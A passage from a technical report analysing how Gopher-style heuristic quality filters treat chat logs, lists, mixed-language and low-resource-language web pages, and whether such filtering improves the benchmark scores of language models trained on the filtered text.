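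This equals 80% when m is 3. For a whole log, m is the average number of words per message, so the log fails the alphabetic-word rule if m is below 3. Replies such as "ok" and "on my way" keep the average low, but one long message can make up for several of them.

The threshold depends heavily on the format of the log:

| What each line contains | Alphabetic share | Average words per message needed |
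|---|---|---|
| Name, message | 100% | none |
| Time with "AM" or "PM", name, message | (m + 2) / (m + 3) | 2 |
| Time, name, message | (m + 1) / (m + 2) | 3 |
| Date, time, name, message | (m + 1) / (m + 3) | 7 |
| Date, time, a separate hyphen, name, message | (m + 1) / (m + 4) | 11 |
| Time in brackets, name and colon, message; every mark counted as a word | (m + 1) / (m + 5) | 15 |

The last row applies to software that, like DataTrove, uses a tokenizer and counts punctuation marks as words when calculating the alphabetic share. Few chats average 15 words a message. The same conversation can pass with 12-hour timestamps and fail with 24-hour ones, because "PM" contains letters.

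Timestamps make some of the other rules easier to pass. A log of 20 two-word messages has only 40 words of conversation, but times and names bring the count to 80, enough to pass the length rule. A time such as 10:42 has five characters, which raises the mean word length. Timestamps also make otherwise identical lines different. Without times and names, a log in which a third of the messages repeated an earlier "ok" or "lol" would exceed the 30% limit on duplicate lines.

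The 40 real words may still contain too few stop words. At the word frequencies in the Brown Corpus, there is a 1% chance that 40 words include fewer than two different stop words. That chance rises to 16% if the writers use each stop word half as often, which seems reasonable for quick messages. A 20-line log can therefore pass the length rule because its timestamps count as words, and still fail the stop-word rule because timestamps aren't stop words.

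Channel names are another problem, because many chat systems mark them with a hash sign. If every line begins with the time, the channel and the name, a line with an m-word message has m + 3 words and one hash sign. The hash ratio is then 1 / (m + 3), which stays within the 10% limit only if messages average at least seven words. A log of four-word messages passes the alphabetic-word rule at 86% but fails the hash rule at 14%, and a log of one-word messages fails both.

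Many people also end messages with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. If more than 30% of the lines end that way, the log fails the ellipsis-line rule, however long the messages are.

Some toolkits have further rules that affect text with timestamps. NVIDIA lists a filter that removes documents that are more than 15% numbers. A chat log in which each line has a four-digit time, a short name and two short words could easily exceed that limit if the filter counts characters.

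It is unknown how many chat logs on the web have these formats. Forum pages usually put the name and date on their own lines and contain longer messages, so they should pass the rules more often than raw logs. Social media sites were among the 20 largest sources of Gopher's web text after filtering, which shows that the rules do not remove all informal conversation. Developers can also bypass the rules by adding conversation as a separate source, as they can with poems. Dolma does this with Reddit.

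### Lists

The bullet-line rule allows up to 90% of a page's lines to start with a bullet. A page with one heading and nine bullets is exactly at the limit and passes, but adding a tenth bullet raises the share to 10 of 11 lines, or 90.9%, and the page fails. Each line without a bullet allows nine bullets, so a page with a heading, an introductory sentence and a footer can have up to 27 bullets.

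The bullet rule caught only 0.04% of the pages that Lucy and colleagues tested, largely because few pages consist of almost nothing but bullets once the extractor has added a heading or a stray menu item. Many lists also reach the rule without recognisable bullets. Browsers draw the bullets in HTML lists, so the text contains a bullet character only if the extractor inserts one, and the filtering software must then recognise that character. Numbered lists do not count.

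Removing the bullet-line rule would therefore save few lists, because lists mostly fail other rules. This ingredient list, made up for the purpose, shows how:

```
Ingredients
- 200 g plain flour
- 100 g cold butter
- 50 g caster sugar
- 40 g chopped walnuts
- 60 ml milk
- 2 tbsp honey
- 1 tsp cinnamon
- 1/2 tsp salt
- 3 red apples
- 2 eggs
- 1 egg yolk
- 1 lemon
```

Splitting at spaces, each hyphen and each quantity counts as a word. The result depends on whether the extractor keeps the hyphens:

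| Rule | With hyphens | Without hyphens |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 51 words: pass | 39 words: fail |
| Word-length rule | 151 / 51 = 2.96: fail | 139 / 39 = 3.56: pass |
| Alphabetic-word rule | 27 / 51 = 53%: fail | 27 / 39 = 69%: fail |
| Stop-word rule | 0: fail | 0: fail |
| Bullet-line fraction | 12 / 13 = 92%: fail | 0: pass |

The list fails four rules with its hyphens and three without them. It passes the length rule only when the hyphens are there to count as words. It fails the alphabetic-word and stop-word rules either way, so a developer who wanted to keep the list would have to relax several limits at once.

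The rules reject an ingredient list on a page of its own but usually keep a whole recipe. If a paragraph of method in ordinary sentences follows the version of the list with hyphens, the paragraph needs 69 words to raise the alphabetic share to 80%. That is also enough to fix the other problems. The extra line lowers the bullet-line fraction to 12/14, or 86%, two longer words are enough to correct the mean word length, and 69 words of prose almost certainly contain two stop words.

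Shop pages are often closer to the bare ingredient list, with product names, sizes and prices but very little prose, which fits their high removal rates.

### Lists that another toolkit flagged

Data-Juicer, a toolkit for cleaning training data, has a *"Bad" Data Exhibition* that prints examples its filters caught in well-known datasets. Those filters differ from the Gopher rules, but some examples are short enough to check against the Gopher limits by hand.

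One example is a Wikipedia page that lists twelve seasons of Barnes F.C., a Victorian football club. Each entry follows the pattern "1862–63 Barnes F.C. season". With a heading and a closing word, the page has exactly 50 words, so it just passes the length rule. Only 38 of those words (76%) contain a letter, so it fails the alphabetic-word rule, and it has no stop words. The phrase "Barnes F.C. season" appears twelve times and makes up 66% of the characters, well over the 18% limit. The most common two-word sequence also exceeds its limit. No two lines are identical, so the page stays within the limits on duplicate lines.

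Another is an index of Wikipedia's pages on politics by year. It opens with a normal sentence and then lists the years from 1960 to 2023, separated by hyphens. Only 21 of its 142 words contain a letter, and the only stop word is "the". It fails the same two rules as the ingredient list.

Data-Juicer also caught a file that contains little except the numbers from 1 to 742, apparently the page numbers of a book. That file fails the alphabetic-word and stop-word rules too, and passes the other limits in the main table. The counts can't distinguish this useless list from the politics index, which helps readers find something. But a language model may not learn much from the index either, because its main use is its links, which extraction has already removed.

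The table of contents of a calligraphy book is a better candidate for a false rejection. The printed part has about 130 words with letters, including "of", "to" and "the", and would pass every rule by itself. However, the file also contains more than a hundred vertical bars, each on its own line. Each bar counts as a word without letters, so the share of words with letters falls well below 80%. The bars also count as copies of one another, which breaks the limit on duplicate lines.

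The exhibition includes no chat logs, but it includes a question from a programming forum about how to encode a silent sound. The question and its answers have 60 words, counting each block of encoded sound as one word. One block has well over a thousand characters, so the mean word length is far above the maximum of 10. The exchange contains several stop words and passes the other limits on words and lines. Dolma's code would probably keep the exchange because the code uses the median word length instead of the mean.

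### The text types against the rules

Percentages in the next table are shares of failing pages, measured by Lucy and colleagues in a study of ten million pages. Each "pass" or "fail" is this report's own calculation for one text of that type. A dash means the result depends on the wording and nobody seems to have measured it. The symbol column covers hash signs and ellipses, and the ingredient lists are the ones worked through above.

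| Text | Length | Word length | Alphabetic words | Stop words | Bullet lines | Ellipsis lines | Symbols | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages in general | 20.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 9.7% | 0.04% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 13.4% |
| "The Red Wheelbarrow" alone | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Villanelle with exact refrains | pass | – | pass | – | pass | – | – | fail |
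| Song with 24 verse lines and a four-line chorus printed three times | pass | – | pass | – | pass | – | – | fail |
| 19-line poem, eight words a line, six lines ending in an ellipsis | pass | – | pass | – | pass | fail | pass | – |
| Chat log of 20 lines: time, name, two words | pass | – | fail | – | pass | – | – | – |
| Chat log of 20 lines: time, channel with hash sign, name, four words | pass | – | pass | – | pass | – | fail | – |
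| Ingredient list with hyphens | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Ingredient list without hyphens | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ingredient list with hyphens and 69 words of method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| List of football seasons | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Index of years in politics | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

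## What happens to pages in other scripts or in several languages?

The Gopher rules are designed for English pages, with spaces between words. Russian and Arabic also put spaces between words, so a normal page in either language passes most of the rules and fails the stop-word rule, which is the right result for an English corpus. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so splitting their text at spaces does not give a meaningful word count.

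### Writing without spaces

A Chinese translation of the ferry paragraph has about 85 characters and no spaces. Software that splits text at spaces counts it as one 85-character word, far above the maximum mean word length of 10. An article of 30 such paragraphs has only 30 "words", so it also fails the length rule. Thai writers put spaces between clauses or sentences, so a Thai page has more "words", but each is still at least a whole clause.

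Splitting the text into single characters causes the opposite failure, because every word has a length of 1, below the English minimum of 3. Chinese text also fails the minimum when a Chinese tokenizer splits it correctly. The translation's first sentence, 渡船早上七点离开小岛，大多数在大陆工作的人都得坐这班船, has 26 characters apart from punctuation and about 17 words, a mean of 1.5 characters per word. Thai words are longer, and the *Mangosteen* team could keep both limits once it had a Thai tokenizer.

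Chinese text fails the stop-word rule no matter how the software splits it into words, because it lacks the English stop words. It also fails the alphabetic-word rule in software that, like RedPajama-V2, counts only the letters A to Z as alphabetic.

### A page that is part English and part Chinese

Suppose that English words average 4.7 characters, that unspaced clauses average 15, and that c is the share of clauses among all the units between spaces. The mean word length is then

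4.7(1 − c) + 15c = 4.7 + 10.3c

This exceeds 10 when c is above 5.3 / 10.3, or about 51%. By then the clauses contain 77% of the page's characters. (Dolma's median gives almost the same threshold, because the middle word becomes a clause once clauses are more than half of the units.)

The next table applies this to a page of 100 units. The last column uses the earlier formula for the stop-word rule and counts only the English words.

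| Clauses per 100 units | Share of characters in clauses | Mean word length | Units with a letter from A to Z | Chance of failing the stop-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.7 | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 44% | 6.8 | 80% | under 0.01% |
| 40 | 68% | 8.8 | 60%: fail | 0.07% |
| 50 | 76% | 9.9 | 50%: fail | 0.26% |
| 60 | 83% | 10.9: fail | 40%: fail | 1% |
| 80 | 93% | 12.9: fail | 20%: fail | 15% |
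| 90 | 97% | 14.0: fail | 10%: fail | 50% |

In software that counts only A to Z as letters, the alphabetic-word rule is the first to reject the page, once it has more than 20 clauses. In other software that rule never applies, and a page can be three-quarters Chinese and still pass every rule. The stop-word rule is the only one meant to check for English, but it is the last to have much effect, because 40 English words nearly always include two of the eight stop words.

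More accurate word splitting makes the English limits stricter for these pages. If a tokenizer divides the Chinese into words averaging 1.5 characters, the page's average word length falls below the minimum of 3 once about 27% of its characters are Chinese. A page with half its characters in Chinese would pass the word-length rule with crude splitting but fail it with accurate splitting, so a developer who changes the tokenizer has to change the limits too.

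Pages written mostly in English pass easily. An article of 400 English words with a dozen three-character Chinese names has a mean word length of 4.65. Parallel translations also pass, because the whole translation counts as a single word. If the Chinese version of the ferry paragraph follows the English one, the page has 61 words with a mean length of (243 + 85) / 61, or 5.4, and the English half contains seven stop words.

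The extractor may have removed the Chinese half by then. NVIDIA's *Stop Words in Text Processing* says that NeMo Curator's extractors test stop-word density using separate lists for Chinese (794 words), Japanese (134) and Thai (115). A Chinese paragraph scored against the English list has a density of zero and would look like boilerplate. The page would then enter the corpus as ordinary English, without its translation.

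### Hindi and English in the same letters

Many people switch between languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Hindi speakers often do this online and write both languages in Latin letters. This sentence was made up as an example:

> Yaar kal meeting ke baad I was so tired ki ghar aake seedha so gaya.

The sentence means "Man, after the meeting yesterday I was so tired that I came home and went straight to sleep". Its mean word length is 54 / 15, or 3.6, and every word has a letter, so only the stop-word rule is a problem. The English translation contains four of the eight stop words, but the original contains none because most of the original's small grammatical words are Hindi.

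The result therefore depends on where the writer switches languages. On a 100-word page that alternates between full sentences in English and Hindi, about 50 words are in English sentences, and the chance of failing the stop-word rule is 0.26%. On a 50-word page of the same kind, it is about 8%. A page that puts English nouns into Hindi sentences may contain no English stop words, however long it is.

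A page in another language can still pass by accident, so two stop words are weak evidence that a page is in English. "Jab hum wahan the to baarish ho rahi thi" ("when we were there, it was raining") is entirely Hindi, but it contains "the", a common spelling of the word for "were", and "to", a common spelling of the word for "then". Danish also has both "to", which means "two", and "have", which means the same as in English.

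Many mixed pages probably never reach the rules, because language identification comes first. The classifier divides its confidence among all the languages it covers, so a mixed page may not score highly for any of them. About 40% of all documents reached FineWeb's English threshold of 0.65, and *FineWeb2* starts from the other 60%. A second classifier, GlotLID, then assigns each page one main language, and the page must reach that language's threshold, which is one standard deviation below the median score of the language's pages, limited to between 0.3 and 0.9.

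The threshold for Hindi in its own script is 0.68. Suppose, for simplicity, that both classifiers gave a page the same scores and that its English and Hindi scores added up to 1. The page would then be missing from both corpora if its English score was between 0.32 and 0.65. FineWeb2 excludes English, so it omits any page that GlotLID labels as English, even one that narrowly missed FineWeb's threshold.

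The Hindi threshold may also be stricter than necessary. When the FineWeb2 team trained models on Hindi text filtered at different thresholds, the models trained at 0.48 and 0.56 scored best. Those thresholds removed 5% and 10% of the data, while a threshold of 0.68 removes a little over 20%. The models' scores differed only slightly, and the team did not check how many of the low-scoring pages were mixed.

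Hindi in Latin letters is even harder to handle. GlotLID has separate labels for some languages in different scripts, such as Arabic in Latin letters, which should help with pages that are entirely in one language. But a page that alternates between romanised Hindi and English still gets a single label. No published study seems to have counted how many code-switched pages language identification removes.

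### How many mixed pages get through, and are they useful?

Some mixed pages do survive the whole process. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for them in 240 billion tokens of English, German, Spanish and French from FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2. They ran a language classifier on each sentence and averaged the scores by sentence length, which gave each page a share P for English and for the other language. They then calculated the entropy

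H = −Σ P log P

which is zero for a page in one language and highest for an even mix. Pages with H above 0.1 became candidates. With natural logarithms, a second language needs only about 2% of a page to reach that level. About 5% of the corpus qualified, and a large language model confirmed that about 2% was really bilingual.

Shao and colleagues classed 72% of the bilingual pages as code-switching, 14% as parallel translations and 14% as unrelated fragments, such as a French notice about Flash Player at the end of an English article. Their broad definition of code-switching covers forum discussions in two languages, but also articles that quote a foreign phrase, which no filter is likely to remove.

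To find out whether these pages matter, the researchers trained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters, four for each pair of English with another language. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and the scores here are averages over six directions:

| Training text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All pages | 22.3 |
| Without bilingual pages | 9.8 |
| Without bilingual pages, except parallel translations | 20.2 |
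| Without bilingual pages, except code-switching | 12.4 |

Removing the bilingual pages, which made up 2% of the total, lowered the translation score by more than half. Adding back only the parallel pages restored most of the loss. Code-switching pages raised the English-to-French score from 12.1 to 17.4 but lowered the English-to-German score from 5.0 to 4.6. Without any bilingual pages, question answering across languages got up to 10% worse, and other tasks changed little.

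The Gopher rules therefore handle the most valuable mixed pages in this experiment well. A thesis abstract in French and English has normal word lengths and plenty of English stop words. The language identification threshold is more likely to remove it. However, the corpora had already been through both kinds of filter, so the 2% doesn't show how many pages they had lost. All four languages also use spaces and Latin letters.

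Other researchers disagree about the value of code-switching. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) calls it "key to multilingual capabilities". The team found that the types of code-switching already in a pretraining corpus differed in how much they helped transfer between languages, and reported large gains from adding synthetic examples. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), Rooryck, Cai and colleagues used a language model to insert switches into a 100-million-word corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Small models trained on the result represented equivalent sentences more similarly, especially across scripts. They also did better on the study's English-learning benchmark when the switching came early in training and monolingual text came last.

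*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found no such benefit for English and Arabic. The researchers used a dictionary to swap individual words in 1% to 60% of documents, and saw no sharing of knowledge between the languages at any proportion. Word-by-word substitution produces stranger text than a language model's rewriting, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both this experiment and the one with English, Dutch and Chinese used artificial switches, so neither gives direct evidence about real pages by bilingual writers. Shao and colleagues trained models on real pages and found modest, uneven gains.

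### Limits set by native speakers

BigScience, a research collaboration, made an early attempt to adapt this kind of filtering to many languages. It built ROOTS, a corpus covering 46 languages, and used it to train the model BLOOM. BigScience had its own set of rules, related to Gopher's. One required a minimum share of function words, such as articles and prepositions, so longer pages needed more of them. Gopher requires only two stop words, regardless of the page's length.

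For the part of ROOTS that came from Common Crawl, native speakers of 13 languages chose the limits with a tool that showed them which pages each setting would discard. The project also changed how it counted words in Vietnamese, which puts spaces between syllables, so one word can look like two or three. The software added pairs and triples of neighbouring syllables to its list of words. Hugging Face's *text-data-filtering*, the public version of the tool, includes a file of limits and another of stop words. A language with no entry in the limits file gets a default set.

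The share of documents removed ranged from 5.2% for Basque to 48.8% for Bengali, with English at 17.2%. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the Bengali pages were much worse or the people who chose the Bengali limits were stricter. The approach also needs a willing speaker of every language, and even this large project found speakers for only 13 of the languages it wanted to filter this way.

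CulturaX, a later corpus in 167 languages, reused the ROOTS rules but did not have speakers of each language choose the thresholds. It set each minimum at the 10th percentile of the language's own documents and each maximum at the 90th (Daðason and Loftsson, 2024, *Unsupervised Outlier Detection for Language-Independent Text Quality Filtering*). This discarded about 39% of all documents. Percentile thresholds adapt to any language, but they remove a tenth of the documents on every measure, however good those documents are.

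### How FineWeb2 chose its limits

*FineWeb2* automated the process for more than a thousand languages and tested several ways of doing it. The first step was splitting text into words. The team collected tokenizers for as many languages as it could and used a family tree of languages to reuse them for close relatives, so Sicilian, for example, uses the Italian one.

For stop words, the software counts words in each language's Wikipedia and keeps those above a set frequency. The number of stop words varies because languages divide the work differently. German has "der", "die" and "das" where English has only "the". If fewer than eight words remain after the removal of numbers and symbols, the software lowers the frequency threshold. (On English Wikipedia this method does not produce Gopher's eight words, so Rae and colleagues must have chosen theirs in some other way.)

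Several Gopher limits stay the same in every language, including the minimum of 50 words and the limits on symbols, bullets and ellipses. This is not quite neutral, since Turkish often puts into one word what English says in three or four. The limits on mean word length, words without letters and repetition do change. The team compared these methods of setting them:

- Keep the English limit.
- Cut off 10% of a reference collection (called 10Tail).
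- Put the limit as many standard deviations from the language's mean as the English limit is from the English mean (MeanStd).
- Scale the limit by the ratio of the two languages' medians (MedianRatio).
- Choose the limit that removes the same share of text as the English limit removes in English (Quantile).

Under MedianRatio, for example, if typical word lengths were 4.7 characters in English and 1.5 in Chinese, the limits of 3 and 10 would become about 1 and 3.2, and normal Chinese would pass.

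The team took its statistics from either Wikipedia or Common Crawl. It trained 207 models on 29 billion tokens each, covering nine languages and three groups of filters, and ranked the methods within each language. The table shows the average ranks for the two groups of Gopher rules, where 1 is best. A dash means the team did not train the models, because the limits would have removed either over 75% of the text in at least one language or no text at all.

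| Method | Statistics from | Quality rules (of 8) | Repetition rules (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| English limits | | – | 4.22 |
| 10Tail | Common Crawl | 5.22 | 3.33 |
| 10Tail | Wikipedia | 4.44 | – |
| MeanStd | Common Crawl | – | **2.22** |
| MeanStd | Wikipedia | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| MedianRatio | Common Crawl | 3.89 | – |
| MedianRatio | Wikipedia | 4.22 | – |
| Quantile | Common Crawl | 4.56 | 4.11 |
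| Quantile | Wikipedia | **3.22** | 4.00 |

The English quality limits did not reach the training stage, presumably because they removed too much. The English repetition limits worked better in other languages and usually gave better results than no filtering, which makes sense because detecting a repeated line doesn't depend on the language. FineWeb2 adopted the best method in each column. Its quality rules then removed an average of 47% of the text in the nine languages, and its repetition rules removed 26%.

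Adapting the limits is clearly better than leaving them unchanged, but the evidence for one method over another is weaker. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores were, and the second-best method for the quality rules was less than one place behind on average. The best method also differs between the two columns, so these results don't give developers a general rule to copy. The team found that pipelines designed by experts for a single language could still do better than its own.

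### Each page still has one language

Separate limits for each language can help mixed pages pass. If FineWeb2 labelled the bilingual ferry page as Chinese, a Chinese tokenizer would find about 117 words with a mean length of 2.8. That mean is below the English minimum but within the Chinese limits in the illustration above, and the Chinese half would easily supply two Chinese stop words. A page like this is more likely to be rejected because its language score is too low for it to get a label than because of its word lengths.

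The single label also doesn't show which of the pages that pass the filters contain several languages. A developer who wants to study or keep these pages has to run a classifier on individual sentences, as Shao and colleagues did. GlotLID has special labels for damaged text and unsupported scripts, but *FineWeb2* mentions none for text in several languages.

Some newer methods look for unusual pages instead of applying fixed limits. Daðason and Loftsson tested this on 2,000 Icelandic documents that people had labelled as high or low quality. The high-quality documents formed one dense cluster on measures such as stop-word share, and software that flagged everything outside it did about as well as the best set of hand-written rules. *DCAD-2000* (2025) applies a similar idea to 2,282 languages, using eight features, including the stop-word share and the language score.

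These methods avoid setting a limit for each language, but they may reject more pages that mix languages, because such pages have unusual values on the measures the methods use. Largely non-Icelandic text was also labelled low quality in the Icelandic test, so a filter that discarded bilingual pages could still score well.

### Small languages have little text to learn from

Every automatic method needs clean text to set its limits, and errors in language identification make such text scarce for small languages. Let x be a language's true share of the web, r the share of its pages that the classifier recognises, and f the share of other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. The share of pages with that label that really are in the language is

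xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Suppose a language accounts for one page in a million. If a classifier recognises 95% of those pages and mislabels one in 10,000 of all other pages as being in that language, only about 0.9% of the pages in the resulting corpus are actually in the language.

FineWeb2's first attempt to collect text in Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, produced two terabytes of supposed Dagbani, most of it English and German. The stop-word filter should have caught this but removed very little, because its list of Dagbani words included English ones. These came from Wikipedia, where editors of small editions often copy English articles to translate later. After the team removed articles that looked English or used the wrong script and rebuilt the list, the filter rejected over 99% of the text.

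For low-resource languages with this kind of contamination, the team added a check for words that are common in the language and rare elsewhere. About a third of 1,900 languages had contamination above 10% by this measure. Native speakers reviewed samples of 2,000 documents in three languages. With the word check, the share of documents actually in the language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, but only from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, spoken in Iran, and from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic.

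For Nigerian Pidgin, the check instead rejected genuine pages, because the language shares so much vocabulary with English that its list of distinctive words was short. The team recovered some of these pages by looking for terms such as "pidgin" or "naija" in the web address. This works for a BBC Pidgin article, but not for a personal page whose address lacks these terms.

Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2*, 70% get more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. If a language has no Wikipedia, its filter limits come from the collection used to train GlotLID, and for many languages the only clean text in that collection is the Bible. For those languages, the limits on word length are based on scripture, and the filter applies them to recipes and forum posts.

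## Do models trained on text filtered by these rules perform better?

Small models trained on filtered text usually score higher than identical models trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. The advantage is less clear for larger models, and it disappears in at least one experiment with longer training. Nearly all of these comparisons combine the Gopher rules with other filters, so they don't show how much the rules contribute by themselves.

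### How such a test works

Researchers train two models with the same size and settings on the same number of tokens, one from the filtered corpus and the other from the unfiltered one. They then compare the models' scores on benchmarks (sets of test questions) or their loss on text that neither model has seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

To test each version of the FineWeb corpus, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of about 28 billion tokens, and averaged their scores. The eight benchmarks cover science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. They chose benchmarks on which small models score above chance, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs, and they cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions.

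In such a test, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two models could easily be chance. If a model answers 40% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the average of eight such scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Comparing two models is somewhat more precise than these figures suggest because both answer the same questions.

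The test also measures the value of each token rather than of the whole corpus. A filter that discards half of the text does not lower its score by doing so, as long as the other half is enough to train the model, which it nearly always is for a small model.

### The Gopher team's own comparison

In 2021 Rae and colleagues trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each stage of their web pipeline, using 5 GB of text per stage. They measured the loss on three tasks, including Curation Corpus (summaries of news articles) and LAMBADA (predicting words in passages from books). Applying the heuristic filters "dramatically" improved performance, and removing duplicate documents improved it further. The model trained on the finished corpus also beat models trained on C4 and on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

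The paper shows the losses in a chart but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The text describes an improvement on all three tasks, but according to the caption, the unfiltered corpus is clearly worse on only two, Curation Corpus and LAMBADA.

This experiment was tiny by current standards. At the paper's rate of 4.22 bytes per token, 5 GB is about 1.2 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's later work on Chinchilla, is 20 tokens per parameter, or 28 billion for a model of this size. Training therefore either stopped very early or repeated the same text many times.

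The choice of tasks probably also favored the filters. News summaries and books are edited prose, so removing pages that don't look like prose should make a model better at predicting them. The result is good evidence that the filters helped with edited prose, but weak evidence about their effect on other text.

### What FineWeb tested, and what it rewarded

Penedo and colleagues tested the Gopher rules together with filters that blocked adult websites and removed pages in other languages. Models trained on the filtered text scored clearly higher than models trained on text without this filtering, but the researchers did not test the Gopher rules separately. *Mangosteen*'s Thai results and *CuraWeb*'s overall gain have the same limitation.

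They did test later filters one at a time. To find candidates, they computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same web snapshot, and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave them 16 possible rules, which they applied to text that had already passed the Gopher rules. The table shows some of the results:

| A document must have | Tokens removed | Average score |
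|---|---|---|
| At least 12% of lines ending in punctuation | 10.1% | 42.85 |
| Few characters in duplicate lines | 12.5% | 42.78 |
| At most 67% of lines shorter than 30 characters | 3.4% | 42.65 |
| Less repetition of five- to ten-word sequences than Gopher allows | 10.9% | 42.60 |
| Less repetition of its most frequent two- to four-word sequences than Gopher allows | 56.7% | 42.58 |
| At least nine words per line on average | 4.5% | 42.27 |

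All 16 scores fall between 42.03 and 42.93, so the ranking is uncertain. Tightening Gopher's limits on the most frequent word sequences removed more than half of the tokens, but the score was no better than with a rule that removed about 3%. This suggests that stricter repetition limits are not worth the text they remove, but it doesn't show whether the original limits are.

The team adopted the rules in the first three rows. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

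All three rules can reject verse. Bhyravajjula and colleagues found that about 11% of free-verse lines end in a full stop or question mark, so a typical page of free verse is right at the 12% limit. Poems with short lines can break the line-length rule, as can chat logs and lists. Refrains and choruses can exceed the limit on duplicate lines, which the paper gives as 10% of characters in its text but 1% in its table, compared with 20% in Gopher. At 1%, even Bishop's "One Art", which has a single duplicate line, would fail.

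When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's filters, the rule that deletes lines without closing punctuation gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. The rule also deletes most lines of free verse, but the team left it out because it removed about 30% of all tokens.

### FLUX and the deletion of single lines

The FLUX pipeline provides exact figures for a similar bundle. Gowtham and colleagues trained models with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens from each of four versions of their corpus. The table gives the size of each version after the removal of duplicates, and the average score on nine benchmarks:

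| Filtering | Tokens available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| Document filters added | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| Line deletion and further document filters added | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| Final version: more line deletion, no word blocklist | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The document filters cut the number of tokens by 44.8% and raised the score by 2.5 points. As in FineWeb, the Gopher quality and repetition rules were only some of the filters. The others were NVIDIA's limits on the share of digits and other characters, and C4's blocklist of "bad" words.

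Other figures in the same paper suggest that filtering contributed less. Measured stage by stage, the score rises from 41.23 after text extraction to 42.43 after all the heuristic filters, a gain of 1.2 points, and then to 45.45 after duplicates are removed, a gain of 3.0. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures, and each score comes from a single training run.

Line deletion removes cookie notices, menu items and similar text but keeps the rest of the document. The final version has 16% more tokens and a higher score than the version with only document filters, but it still applies every Gopher rule. The last step removed the word blocklist and added six kinds of line deletion, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The score was still higher without the blocklist, which is a major cause of dialect loss.

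FLUX is also stricter than Gopher about stop words, requiring them to make up at least 20% of a document. Its list must be longer than Gopher's, since Gopher's eight words make up only 18.6% of ordinary prose. FLUX's stop-word rule discarded 6.6 million documents that had already passed the Gopher rules, about 16 times the number recorded in the pipeline's log for Gopher's own stop-word rule.

Deleting lines instead of whole documents can still exclude unusual writing. FLUX deletes every line with fewer than two words, then discards the whole document if the cleaning has removed more than 5% of its words. In "The Red Wheelbarrow", every second line is a single word. A longer poem in the same layout would lose a quarter of its words and then be discarded. By the team's count, the 5% rule discarded 3.0 billion tokens, more than twice the 1.4 billion that the line deletion removed directly.

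The paper's main claim is about the complete FLUX pipeline, including its trained classifiers. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of FLUX text, scored 32.14% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The same model scored 31.98% when trained on text from the DCLM pipeline and 29.88% when trained on FineWeb. According to the paper, FLUX also matched DCLM's average score after 39 billion tokens, using 34.4% less computation.

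The lead over DCLM on MMLU is 0.16 points, less than the standard error of about 0.4 points for a test of roughly 14,000 questions. The lead on the nine-benchmark average is larger, 51.92 to 50.48. But one of the two classifiers learned to select web text that resembles practice questions from those nine benchmarks, so a good score on them is less surprising.

Without the classifiers, FLUX beat FineWeb by only 48.53 to 48.05 in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model. The paper's text reports a three-point lead on the ARC-Challenge science benchmark, but the table shows a lead of 0.1 points. The filter design may have a small benefit, but these results do not establish one.

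### Do the filters help with text that is already good?

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) asked whether heuristic filters still help once a classifier has picked out the best text. Their filters combined the Gopher rules, C4's rules and a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia and books. They identified high-quality text with FineWeb-Edu's classifier for educational value.

The filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that the classifier had rated highly and, judging from the published totals, 23.9% of the rest. By this standard, they were only slightly better than chance at telling good text from bad. Similarly, *Dolma* found that the Gopher rules were nearly independent of a model-based quality score.

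The researchers then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Web text made up 73% of the mix, and the rest stayed the same throughout:

| Where the filters applied | MMLU | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| None | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only text with lower ratings | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the highly rated text raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points and lowered the other average by 0.3. The average across all nine benchmarks is 60.1 with full filtering, 59.8 with none and 60.3 with the exemption. The exemption therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, and removing the filters altogether reduced it very little.

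The gain on MMLU may come partly from the larger share of good text in the training mix. Exempting that text raises its share of the web tokens from 7.5% to about 9%, and because it is school-like, it should help with a test of school and college subjects.

Su and colleagues wanted more text because developers now train models on 15 trillion tokens or more, and they have to repeat a corpus that is too small. Earlier research that the paper cites found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text. A filter that seems harmless in a short test can therefore hurt a model in a long training run, where the text that remains has to be repeated more often.

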